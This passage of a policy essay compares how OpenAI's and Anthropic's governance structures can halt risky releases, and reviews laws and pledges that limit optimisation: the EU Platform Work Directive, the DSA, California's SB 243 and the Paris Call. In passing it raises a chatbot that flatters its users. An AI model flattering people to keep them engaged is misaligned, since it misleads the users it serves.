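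Shareholders may also be able to weaken the trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the required majority grows over time, as the technology becomes more powerful. A critical post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, cites the failsafe as a reason to doubt the trust's power. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (October 2026), the LessWrong contributor loops found no failsafe in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed that it was in the trust agreement, which is not public.

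| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, with a check on one |
| Profit in safety decisions | Directors may not consider it | Directors may balance it against public benefit |
| Power to halt a release | The safety committee has it explicitly | The prospectus does not clearly assign it |
| Main doubt | Nine of 11 foundation directors also sit on the company's board | Outsiders cannot read the trust agreement |

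The third row is uncertain for Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. But Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, unless the committee intervenes.

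Neither structure is designed for ordinary divergence. Anthropic does not expect its trust to intervene in daily decisions or normal commercial strategy, and created it mainly for extreme events. OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know whether the committee could stop a chatbot because it flatters its users. If a usage target makes a product slightly worse for everyone, the problem will probably never reach either body. The company still needs people lower down who can object, so OpenAI's promise to block launches that worry its testers matters even with a safety committee.

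### Laws that limit optimisation directly

Most corporate law concerns who decides. A few laws restrict what an organisation may do with an automated system, whoever owns it.

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The directive gives workers the right to get information about the software that manages them, to have a person review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. This comes close to a legal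 duty of restraint, because a platform may not speed up deliveries by pressing its couriers beyond those limits.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The four are apparently Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). In the other 23 countries, workers generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform until their parliament acts. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law when they implement the directive.

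The directive does not cover most people managed by software. CEPS cites a survey in which one in four EU workers had their schedules set automatically, many of them in ordinary workplaces. It gives Germany as a good example of how to involve workers. A 2021 law there gives works councils a say in the use of AI and the right to bring in outside technical experts. This could work well where employees are organised, since they know what the metric leaves out, but a courier with no colleagues to consult may benefit more from a fixed limit.

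The EU's Digital Services Act instead gives users a choice. Since August 2023, the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have had to offer a version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict what someone likes or will do. A user who chooses this option on a social network might see posts in chronological order.

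This limits only personalisation, so a platform can still optimise for engagement by ranking posts by how much they get from everyone. Users also have to find the option and keep it switched on. In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to make the choice easier to reach on Facebook and Instagram and to stop undoing it when users reopened the apps. A platform can technically comply with such a rule while nearly everyone stays in the personalised feed, so platforms could usefully publish the share of people who use the alternative.

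California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to chatbots that act as friends or partners. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know that a user is a minor, then at least every three hours they must remind the user to take a break and say that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

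An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that provision before they passed the bill. The law therefore interrupts a long conversation but lets a company train its chatbot to start another one. A court can easily check the three-hour rule, but it would be harder to check whether a chatbot is "encouraging" more use, since giving good answers does that too. Legislators who want to limit optimisation often have to choose between a precise rule that misses most of the problem and a broad one that is hard to enforce.

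### The Paris Call

Companies can also jointly promise restraint without waiting for a law. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed a declaration known as the Paris Call. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to being able to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use, and to disclosing known risks. Developers also commit to supporting outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

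The Paris Call contains no deadlines. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, it sets no common level of risk at which a company must stop, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as supporters, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies.

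In the two-firm game, such a pledge does not change the profits. A company that delays outside testing can say that testing was not yet appropriate, because the pledge sets no deadline. Signatories also still have to compete with Google and Meta. The pledge could still help, because signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. If they do, each will notice sooner when another stops complying, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Adding a date for the first set of results would be easy and would show whether the signatories were serious.

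### Telling restraint from publicity

A company that holds back can look the same from outside as one that only claims to, as with Niu's governments with few recorded failures. An outsider therefore needs evidence that would be different if the company's claim were false.

Restraint means giving something up, so the most useful evidence of it is a record of what the company has sacrificed. Suppose a working safety gate delays one release in ten on average, while a sham gate delays none. A working gate would still let 20 releases in a row through without a delay about 12 per cent of the time, so such a record is a reason to suspect a sham but does not prove it. Two delays would be more reassuring, provided that the company explains them, because it could have delayed two unimportant products for show.

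| Claim | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| "Our safety team can stop a launch" | The number of launches it delayed, with dates and reasons |
| "We care about users, not usage" | Pay and promotion rules that leave out usage figures |
| "We will slow down" | A stated limit, and a date when outsiders can check it |
| "Independent experts test our models" | Experts who can publish results the company dislikes |

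Without a stated pace, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to the Security Council. Not For Private Gain reports that the company restarted its largest training run on 28 August, less than four weeks before Altman spoke. The restart doesn't contradict the promise, since a company can slow down without stopping.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The programme has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Its value will depend on whether the assessors publish findings that OpenAI would rather have kept private, and whether OpenAI invites them back afterwards.

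A limit that a company announces after a scandal or a lawsuit may be real, but it is weaker evidence of lasting restraint than one it adopted while its numbers were good. The charity can easily pass this test by telling its funder about the cap of 50 letters in the grant application, explaining that the other helpline will report more, and offering to let the funder choose ten letters at random and have a housing lawyer read them.
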